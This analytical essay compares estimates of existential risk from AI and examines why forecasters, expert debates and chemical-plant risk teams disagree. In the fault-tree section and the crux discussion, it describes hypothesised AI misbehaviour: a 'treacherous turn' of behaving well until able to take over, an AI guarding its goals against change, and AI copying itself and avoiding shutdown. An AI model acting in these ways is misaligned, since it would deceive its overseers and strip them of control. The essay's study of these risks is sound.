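
The difference between 0.2% and 1% doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' products. Suppose three people judge two premises. One answers 10% and 80%, another 80% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median is 10% for each premise, and the product of those medians is 1%. But the three people's products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%.

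Their answers also depended on how the questions defined the technology. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the planning, strategically aware systems Carlsmith describes would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. Carlsmith notes that both can be right because the definitions differ, though he wonders whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap. Replacing 80% with 40% would have lowered the product of the superforecasters' six estimates to about 0.1%. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200.

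Carlsmith changed his mind only a little when he saw the results. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in one fault tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, had already fitted two opposed views into one structure. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the events that would produce it. In their tree, catastrophe requires six things:

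- superintelligent AI is possible;
- someone creates an AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent;
- people fail to contain it;
- people fail to give it safe goals;
- it fails to develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing else deters it from acting unsafely.

The two views came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagree about three of these steps. On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks a less intelligent AI would struggle to keep up such a complicated deception, so people would notice its bad values in time. Baum and colleagues call this alternative the "sordid stumble".

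Bostrom argues that people trying to give an AI safe goals would find human values far harder to build in than a simple aim such as calculating digits of pi. Goertzel agrees that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but doesn't think they are extraordinarily hard. If people get the goals wrong, Bostrom expects the AI to protect those goals from change, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which could be acceptable to people.

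| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Product | 51% | 10% | 5.1 |

On a logarithmic scale, about half the gap comes from the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals, and only about a tenth from the treacherous turn. However, Baum and colleagues chose all these numbers themselves by interpreting Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings. They also set the other three steps to 100% without justification, and warn that many of their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. So the exercise shows that one structure can represent both views, but the fivefold gap is not evidence of how much the two men actually disagree.

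Which step people disagree about could matter when choosing safety measures. Strict confinement, such as cutting an AI off from the internet, should make containment less likely to fail. But it might also stop the AI from learning human values through contact with people, which would make safe goals less likely. Bostrom has favoured strong isolation, while Goertzel has argued for an open project. Baum and colleagues would choose between these approaches by estimating how much confinement changes the chances of containment failing and of the AI having safe goals, though they don't attempt those estimates.

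### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some reviewers thought Carlsmith's chain of premises itself pushed estimates down. This criticism is called the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carlsmith discusses three ways a chain could mislead.

People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total. Suppose someone thinks each of six premises is 95% likely once the earlier ones have come true. Their estimate should be 74%, but if they write 80% each time to avoid sounding overconfident, they get 26%.

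People may also estimate the later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose an assessor thinks the world is equally likely to handle AI well or badly. Catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 20% chance if the world handles AI well and an 80% chance if it handles AI badly. Taken alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is 26%, because after one failure the world is probably handling AI badly, which makes further failures more likely.

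The other problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For instance, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI.

Some results are what critics of the chain would expect. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage worry in his review, gave inputs that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' overall median was also higher than the product of their median inputs. Neither result is conclusive, because Kokotajlo may have been adding scenarios outside the six premises, and the superforecasters' medians may come from different people.

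Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide steps just as a long one can exaggerate them. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and finding a bias in one way of estimating doesn't show that another way is better. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. When he reversed the premises to describe ways of avoiding catastrophe, he got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. This is a weak test, as he admits, because he was used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A stronger test would randomly assign people to the long or the short version and compare their final estimates.

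Restating a risk estimate as the probability that the disaster won't happen can still make it easier to judge. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him like too much confidence. The check is useful, but it doesn't show that 5% is too low, since people are right to be at least that confident that most specific disasters won't happen.

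### Disagreement about the structure

Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a deeper objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He called the report clear and well-reasoned, but he wanted an argument in which survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. He doubts that smaller accidents will give people a useful warning, because an AI that caused one would have to be capable enough to do great damage but weak enough for people to stop it, and he thinks that range is narrow. He also expects institutions to respond badly to any warnings they get, so humanity could fail even if alignment isn't especially difficult.

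Soares gave 85% for timelines, 95% for a premise like alignment difficulty, and 95% for catastrophe given both. These multiply to 77%. His last input combines three of Carlsmith's premises (high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe), so readers can't tell how far he differs from Carlsmith on disempowerment alone.

An assessor's estimate can depend on whether the premises lead to catastrophe or to survival. Someone who writes 80% for anything that seems likely will put catastrophe at 26% if it requires six likely things, but if survival requires six likely things, they will put survival at 26% and catastrophe at 74%. If their probabilities were consistent, the direction would make no difference, because the chance of catastrophe is always one minus the chance of avoiding it.

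Eli Lifland raises a similar objection but relies more on the number of people who might build dangerous AI. Lifland is a forecaster with Samotsvety, a group that discussed Carlsmith's report section by section. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, where players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, a winning position would be one where nobody is likely to deploy a system that takes power from humanity. He suspects that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider whether a particular system will cause a disaster and forget how many developers have to avoid causing one.

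The number of developers an assessor assumes can have a large effect on the estimate. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 64%. That figure is only an illustration, because developers learn from each other and face the same regulations, so their real chances wouldn't be independent. An assessor who pictured a single developer would still miss most of the risk.

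Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought Lifland's framing was too broad, because an estimate of the chance of a good future has to cover misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even a study limited to obvious catastrophes needs to identify which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

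People who prefer Carlsmith's direction also point out that humanity got through earlier dangers, including the Cold War, without a complete plan for permanent safety. A model that requires such a plan may overestimate the risk because it leaves out the many ways people could avoid disaster without one. Soares would presumably answer that earlier dangers left more time to recover from mistakes. Which structure seems natural to an assessor therefore depends partly on whether they think events lead to disaster unless someone intervenes, which is close to what the model is supposed to estimate.

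Structures can also differ in smaller ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but divides it differently, for instance by including a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. An organisation could run several structures and average the results, but assessors would then have to agree on how much weight each deserves.

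### How to average the answers

Even people who accept Carlsmith's premises can get very different totals from the same set of answers. For a 2022 essay titled "Dissolving AI Risk", a pseudonymous health-economics modeller called Froolow collected probabilities for the premises from members of the online community that discusses AI risk, and recombined them into a large number of synthetic forecasts. The headline result was a risk of 1.6%, the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds converted back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%, about six times as high.

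Froolow treated the spread of forecasts as uncertainty about which kind of world we live in. On that reading, there was a 33.2% chance that we live in a world where the risk was below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that we live in one where it was above 35%. One commenter noticed that this is incompatible with a total risk of 1.6%, because the riskiest worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% of 35%, or 2.7%.

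Another commenter, who worked at the foundation running the essay prize Froolow had entered, made the same point with coins. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether you get a coin that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. Your probability of heads should be 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. Tails would also get about 10%, so the two probabilities wouldn't add to 100%.

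Froolow replied that the essay averaged odds instead of probabilities, which does give 50% here. But the problem returns when the possibilities aren't symmetrical. If you are equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, your overall chance is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so using it would lead you to turn down a bet that wins you $80 or loses you $20, even though the bet would earn you $5 on average.

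One can reasonably use the geometric mean when the numbers are separate people's opinions about the same event. Several people in the discussion, including some of Froolow's critics, considered it a good default for pooling forecasts. The dispute is therefore about what the spread of answers represents. Either average may be defensible if the spread represents different opinions, but if it represents the chances of living in different worlds, as Froolow described it, only the ordinary average gives the probability of catastrophe.

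Froolow cared more about the shape of the distribution than about the summary figure, and used the example of buying a house to explain why. The seller warns of a 10% chance of fire each year, but a builder explains that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance while the others have about 1%. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before choosing between expensive insurance and a quick sale. Froolow is right that the average conceals the difference between houses, but until someone checks the wiring, the buyer's probability of a fire is still the average.

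The essay's method came from a 2018 study of why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. Once the uncertainty in every factor is included, there is a substantial chance that there are none, even though multiplying best guesses for the factors seems to imply that there should be many. The method works there because the question is how often the number of civilisations falls below one, so combinations of low values matter a great deal. The probability of an AI catastrophe is instead an average over all the combinations, so the high ones raise it.

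When the designers of a later software version of Carlsmith's model added uncertainty to its six inputs, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. If the model had instead set out six conditions for survival, the same uncertainty would have lowered the median chance of survival. An assessor who reported medians could therefore make the risk look smaller or larger by choosing whether the six conditions lead to catastrophe or to survival.

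Combining the estimates of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers requires the same choice of averaging rule. If we treat "over 77%" as 77% and "under 0.001%" as 0.001%, the ordinary average is about 17%, the median is about 2.8%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.3%. Leaving out Thorstad's 0.00002% would raise the geometric result to about 3.4%, but the ordinary average only from 17% to 18%. Official estimates could still differ by a factor of 13 if a method fixed all six premises and every reviewer's inputs but left the averaging rule open.

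## What months of structured debate changed

Most of the people who filled in Carlsmith's model never had to defend their numbers to a determined opponent. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice organised debates in which people did, first with 169 participants and then with 22. Neither project used a complete shared method, since participants could reason from any model they liked. But both specified the event and the deadline and asked for explicit probabilities and reasons, so they test the supporters' hope that people's estimates will move closer together when they can see each other's assumptions.

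### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and took participants through four stages of forecasting and discussion. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

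| Median estimate by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Individual answers were much further apart than these medians, as the quartiles that Narayanan and Kapoor cited show.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain this, because the two sides often agreed about near-term AI. For instance, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

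Some tournament participants thought there had been too little argument to change anyone's mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote one of them, Damien Laird, who noticed fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, had half forgotten that intelligent people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, so he wasn't ready to argue against them. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, the tournament is poor evidence about what a serious debate would do.

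### Eight weeks with an opponent

The institute tried to answer these complaints with its next project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

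The groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and could question specialists in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's position and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

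Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
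| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 167, which closes 7% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The ratio between the means barely changed, going from about 53 to 52. The ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate among all 22 people fell from 650 million to 550,000, almost entirely because the lowest estimate rose a thousandfold. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

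The reasons people gave for changing their estimates further weaken the case for debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the public and political response to AI after the recent release of OpenAI's model GPT-4. One of these three cut their estimate from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. So most of the movement that participants explained was a response to news they would have heard without the project.

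The project also had no comparison group that answered twice without a debate. People's estimates can drift without any new argument, as Carlsmith's did with his mood, so the project can't isolate the effect of the discussion. The 22 participants were chosen for their opposed views, so they can't represent AI experts, forecasters or governments. The organisers aimed to recruit people with estimates below 1% or above 10%, and those in between might have been easier to persuade. The result is better evidence against a strong form of the supporters' claim, because these participants were willing to collaborate, had moderators and still ended up far apart.

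*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, suggests this outcome isn't unusual. About 34% of answers described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% called the matter complicated. Some of the scholars had run studies together and could see when each side's theory held, whereas the AI groups could only agree on what to look for in future.

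### Whether they understood each other

Two groups may fail to converge because each is arguing against a distorted version of the other's view. To check for this, the organisers used a final survey to ask for the three best arguments on each side.

The two groups' answers mostly matched. Both reported that sceptics think extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mainly theoretical. Both also reported that the concerned group thinks AI is progressing fast, that alignment is technically difficult, and that competition discourages caution. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem.

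The sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out an important argument, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed. The concerned group had also argued that survival requires many things to go right, which is how Soares wanted to restructure Carlsmith's model. The sceptics could repeat most of the individual arguments, but they may not have seen that their opponents were starting from what survival requires rather than what catastrophe requires.

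### Putting a number on a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change an assessor's estimate. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. Nearly all the questions had a 2030 deadline.

For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Together with their current estimate of catastrophe, these numbers determine what that estimate should become if the event doesn't happen.

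Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower her estimate to 15.7% to be consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

The *value of information* of a crux measures how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate. Write C for the crux and U for the catastrophe. The published figures for Alice follow from this formula, with logarithms in base ten:

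Value = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the size of a move from an old estimate p to a new estimate q. For Alice, D is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives the crux a value of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.217 to her, so the crux provides about 2% of the information she could get.

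That is close to the best the project found for the concerned group as a whole. The results were somewhat better when each person could choose the question most informative to them. The median participant's best question provided 5.3% of the possible information in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

Using logarithms gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But there is still a limit to how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of later giving it 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

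### Why the leading crux closes about 5% of the gap

The question that did most to bring opponents together was whether outside evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that the most advanced AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating outside a laboratory. The evaluators would be METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

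The researchers measured how much a crux would narrow disagreement by comparing every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. The 5% figure comes from the median pair, identified by the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 115 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 139 |
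| They don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 99 |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael's estimate would rise much further than Blake's. Their disagreement would narrow only if evaluators find nothing, and then mainly because Yael's estimate would fall.

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The researchers combined these using the geometric mean of the odds, which is about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 percentage points, about 1 point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected reduction of 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scoring scale instead of in percentage points. On the log gap used earlier to compare estimates, the expected reduction is about 1.5%.

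The crux would reduce disagreement much more between some other pairs. It would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic who starts at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant who starts at 30%. Counting its quick and detailed versions together, it was the most effective crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

An alarming answer could also narrow the disagreement a lot even if the expected narrowing across all answers is small. If evaluators found the abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%, partly because some of its members would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem. The ratio between the medians would fall from 250 to 25. If evaluators found nothing, it would fall only to about 228. The sceptics expect little narrowing on average because they give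 evaluators a 1% chance of finding the abilities. The earlier example of a cyberattack on a power grid had the same pattern.

The institute seems to go too far in suggesting that no single question is likely to close a large disagreement. It reasons that people would already disagree less if one could, but Rosenberg and colleagues themselves describe two imaginary people who put extinction at 1% and 40% and disagree almost entirely about whether AI will soon transform the economy. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if it does and very unlikely if it doesn't, so finding out would remove over 99% of their disagreement. Unlike this pair, the 22 participants usually still disagreed about the risk even after assuming the same near-term event.

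Part of the explanation may be that events by 2030 reveal little about 2100. The participants may also have missed a better question, and nobody asked how they would respond if several of the events happened together. A combination of warnings might persuade someone whom a single warning would not.

### Whose change of mind counts

Some answers would push the groups further apart. The worst crux in this respect was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question with a 2030 deadline, and their median estimate would fall to 6% if the researchers did so. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not change their estimates.

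The median pair for this question would, in expectation, disagree by about 10% more on the researchers' scale. Both people thought the alignment researchers would probably not change their minds. If they didn't, the concerned participant would become slightly more worried and the sceptic's view would not change.

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. So each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Participants may have been deferring to their friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they expected people they trusted to change their minds only if something surprising had happened. Either way, if a shared method asks assessors to accept an expert panel's figures, they would first have to agree on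 whose experts sit on the panel.

Participants disagreed about both how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would mean for the risk. The median forecast in the concerned group was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% among the sceptics. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an AI capable of producing that much growth would be dangerous. Others thought the growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Even if official figures settled whether such growth had happened, the groups could end up further apart on the risk.

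These results are the project's clearest evidence that disagreement moved into the inputs. Participants learned which events mattered to whom, but their final estimates stayed about as far apart as before. The rankings of most individual questions are uncertain because each median is based on about 11 answers, but the two groups' top-ranked cruxes hardly overlapped.

### Where the groups agreed

The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed that AI would probably become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperforms people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically important areas. The median concerned participant gave 88%.

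The two groups also agreed fairly closely about severe harm in the very long run. A separate survey covered extinction caused by AI or its misuse, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the concerned group's was 40%.

| When the harm occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
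|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

(The sceptics' three figures add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

This agreement appeared when the organisers asked about a broader event over a longer period, a question on which the groups had been closer all along. Nobody changed their view, so the disagreement didn't narrow. The finding still gives some support to a shared method, because the choice of event affects whether assessors reach the same verdict. If the limit is 1%, the groups' medians fall on opposite sides of it for existential catastrophe by 2100 but on the same side for severe harm by 2100. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance.

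The two groups disagreed most about what AI systems would do by themselves, which is the part of the problem with no historical record. Their median probabilities that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%, a ratio of 600. For extinction by 2100 through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%, a ratio of about 17.

### Slow change and long arguments

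The sceptics had reasons to think that powerful AI, if developed this century, would leave humanity in charge. Several expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought robots would lag behind software and businesses would take a long time to adopt new systems. Their median forecast was a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

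Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this partly to different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the claim that AI systems would seek power. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted to see the behaviour in real systems.

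Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what to make of this. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to argue in several steps because the historical record doesn't support them, so their reliance on theory here may not reflect how they generally reason. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a serious warning sign. The institute lists two questions for further research that would help here: whether the concerned participants trust multi-step arguments on other subjects, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse.

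Prescribing a model structure would be hard-pressed to remove this disagreement. A detailed chain of steps would suit people who trust multi-step arguments, but a sceptic could give an estimate for every step and still think the exercise was a poor guide to the future.

### How the forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three standard AI tests and at the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

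| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results count against the sceptics' expectation of slow change, or at least against applying it to AI software. But forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, so they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI tests but less accurate on technology that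 somebody has to build and sell. The sceptics draw roughly the same distinction between clever software and AI that runs the world.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to combine answers on questions like these.

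The institute also checked whether people's accuracy on short-run questions correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.12% to one of 20%. The scores may become more useful after 2030, when more of the tournament's questions will have answers.

### What would count as a change of mind

The scores cover the tournament, not the 22 participants' forecasts on the crux questions. The leading crux can't get a negative answer before its deadline of 31 December 2030, but evaluators could give a positive one earlier. For that, METR or a similar group would have to conclude that the most advanced models had all three abilities, so an alarming incident would not be enough by itself.

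People may also disagree about whether a finding meets the conditions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought one condition would be much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, because people would need a team of engineers to attempt it. One sceptic in the project warned that the models might barely have the abilities, and that the question didn't require them to harm anyone.

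The institute stopped collecting tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, and the collaboration ended in May 2023. The medians of 0.12% and 20% therefore describe what these people believed before the AI advances of the next three years. Finding out whether they have since changed their minds would require asking them the same question again.

Their conditional forecasts give a baseline for judging those answers. If evaluators report all three abilities before the deadline, the median sceptic should put the risk at about 1%. If the sceptics accept the finding and still say 0.1%, either something else has reassured them in the meantime or the question was never the crux they thought it was.

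## What chemical safety and climate economics show

Chemical safety offers a stricter test of a shared method than the AI debates did. European analysts have several times estimated the risks of the same plant and compared their answers, and the Netherlands later required a single calculation method by law. US agencies have tried something similar in pricing carbon dioxide emissions.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

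The best-documented comparison is the ASSURANCE project, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001 with European Commission funding. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams came from organisations that analyse such risks professionally, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO.

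The store was real, with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and facilities for unloading ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site once and question its staff. Each team looked for possible accidents in its own way. The teams then agreed on a common list to assess, which included broken pipes and burst tanks.

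Six of the seven teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and for some accidents their estimates differed by a factor of more than 10,000. One team expected a ten-inch pipe to break once in 2,500 years, while another expected it once in 50 million years. For a truck's unloading arm breaking or coming loose, the estimates ranged from once in 270 years to once in about 7 million years. Both gaps are wider than the one between Dean Ball and Max Tegmark, even though the teams were professionals studying ordinary industrial equipment.

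Most of the disagreement about the ten-inch pipe had little to do with how often pipes break. The teams calculated the frequency of a break roughly like this:

Breaks per year = failure rate per metre × length of pipe × fraction of the year in use

The table compares two of the teams, which the project identified only by number.

| | Team 4 | Team 7 | Ratio | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per metre per year | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 2 | 0.30 |
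| Length of pipe | 100 m | 900 m | 9 | 0.95 |
| Hours in use per year | 20 | 8,760 | 438 | 2.64 |
| Breaks per year | 0.000000023 | 0.00018 | 7,900 | 3.90 |

(The two teams' published estimates are slightly lower than these products.)

The failure rate accounts for about 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all the rest comes from the teams' different assumptions about the length of the pipe and how often ammonia flowed through it. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff and the ambiguous wording of the accident descriptions.

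### What the common inputs changed

The project then set common values for these details and asked the teams to recalculate. The teams were to assume that every pipe was 10 metres long, that three of the five pipes were in use for 8,000 hours a year, and that eight ships and ten trucks unloaded each year. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after this change.

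| Accident | First estimates | Common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Twenty-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Eight-inch feed pipe leaks | 42 | 26 |
| Four-inch supply pipe breaks | 12 | 19 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 620 |
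| Ship's tank breaks | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |
| Refrigerated storage tank breaks | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised storage tank bursts | 26 | 33 |

The median ratio fell from about 150 to 44, and the pipe accidents account for the improvement. For the six accidents involving tanks and unloading arms, the median ratio rose from about 200 to 430.

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining range as one to two orders of magnitude except for the truck's unloading arm, but in their figures the range also exceeds two orders of magnitude for the ship's arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank. The report's closing summary repeats nearly all the recalculated figures, so someone who reads only the summary will see a sixfold disagreement about the ten-inch pipe but not the original 20,000-fold disagreement.

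The common inputs explain much of that fall, but not all of it. Four of the five teams that assessed the pipe reported almost exactly the figure the formula gives for 10 metres and 8,000 hours. Team 7's failure rate, for instance, gives 1.8 breaks per million years, the same figure the team reported.

Team 3 had already assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, so the new rules shouldn't have changed its estimate, but it fell from 400 breaks per million years to 4.6. The first estimate had come mainly from the chance that something would hit the pipe from outside, and the team presumably removed or greatly reduced that cause. If Team 3 had kept its first estimate, the ratio would have dropped only to 500. The team may have corrected a mistake, or it may have given way because the others had much lower numbers. The published figures don't show which.

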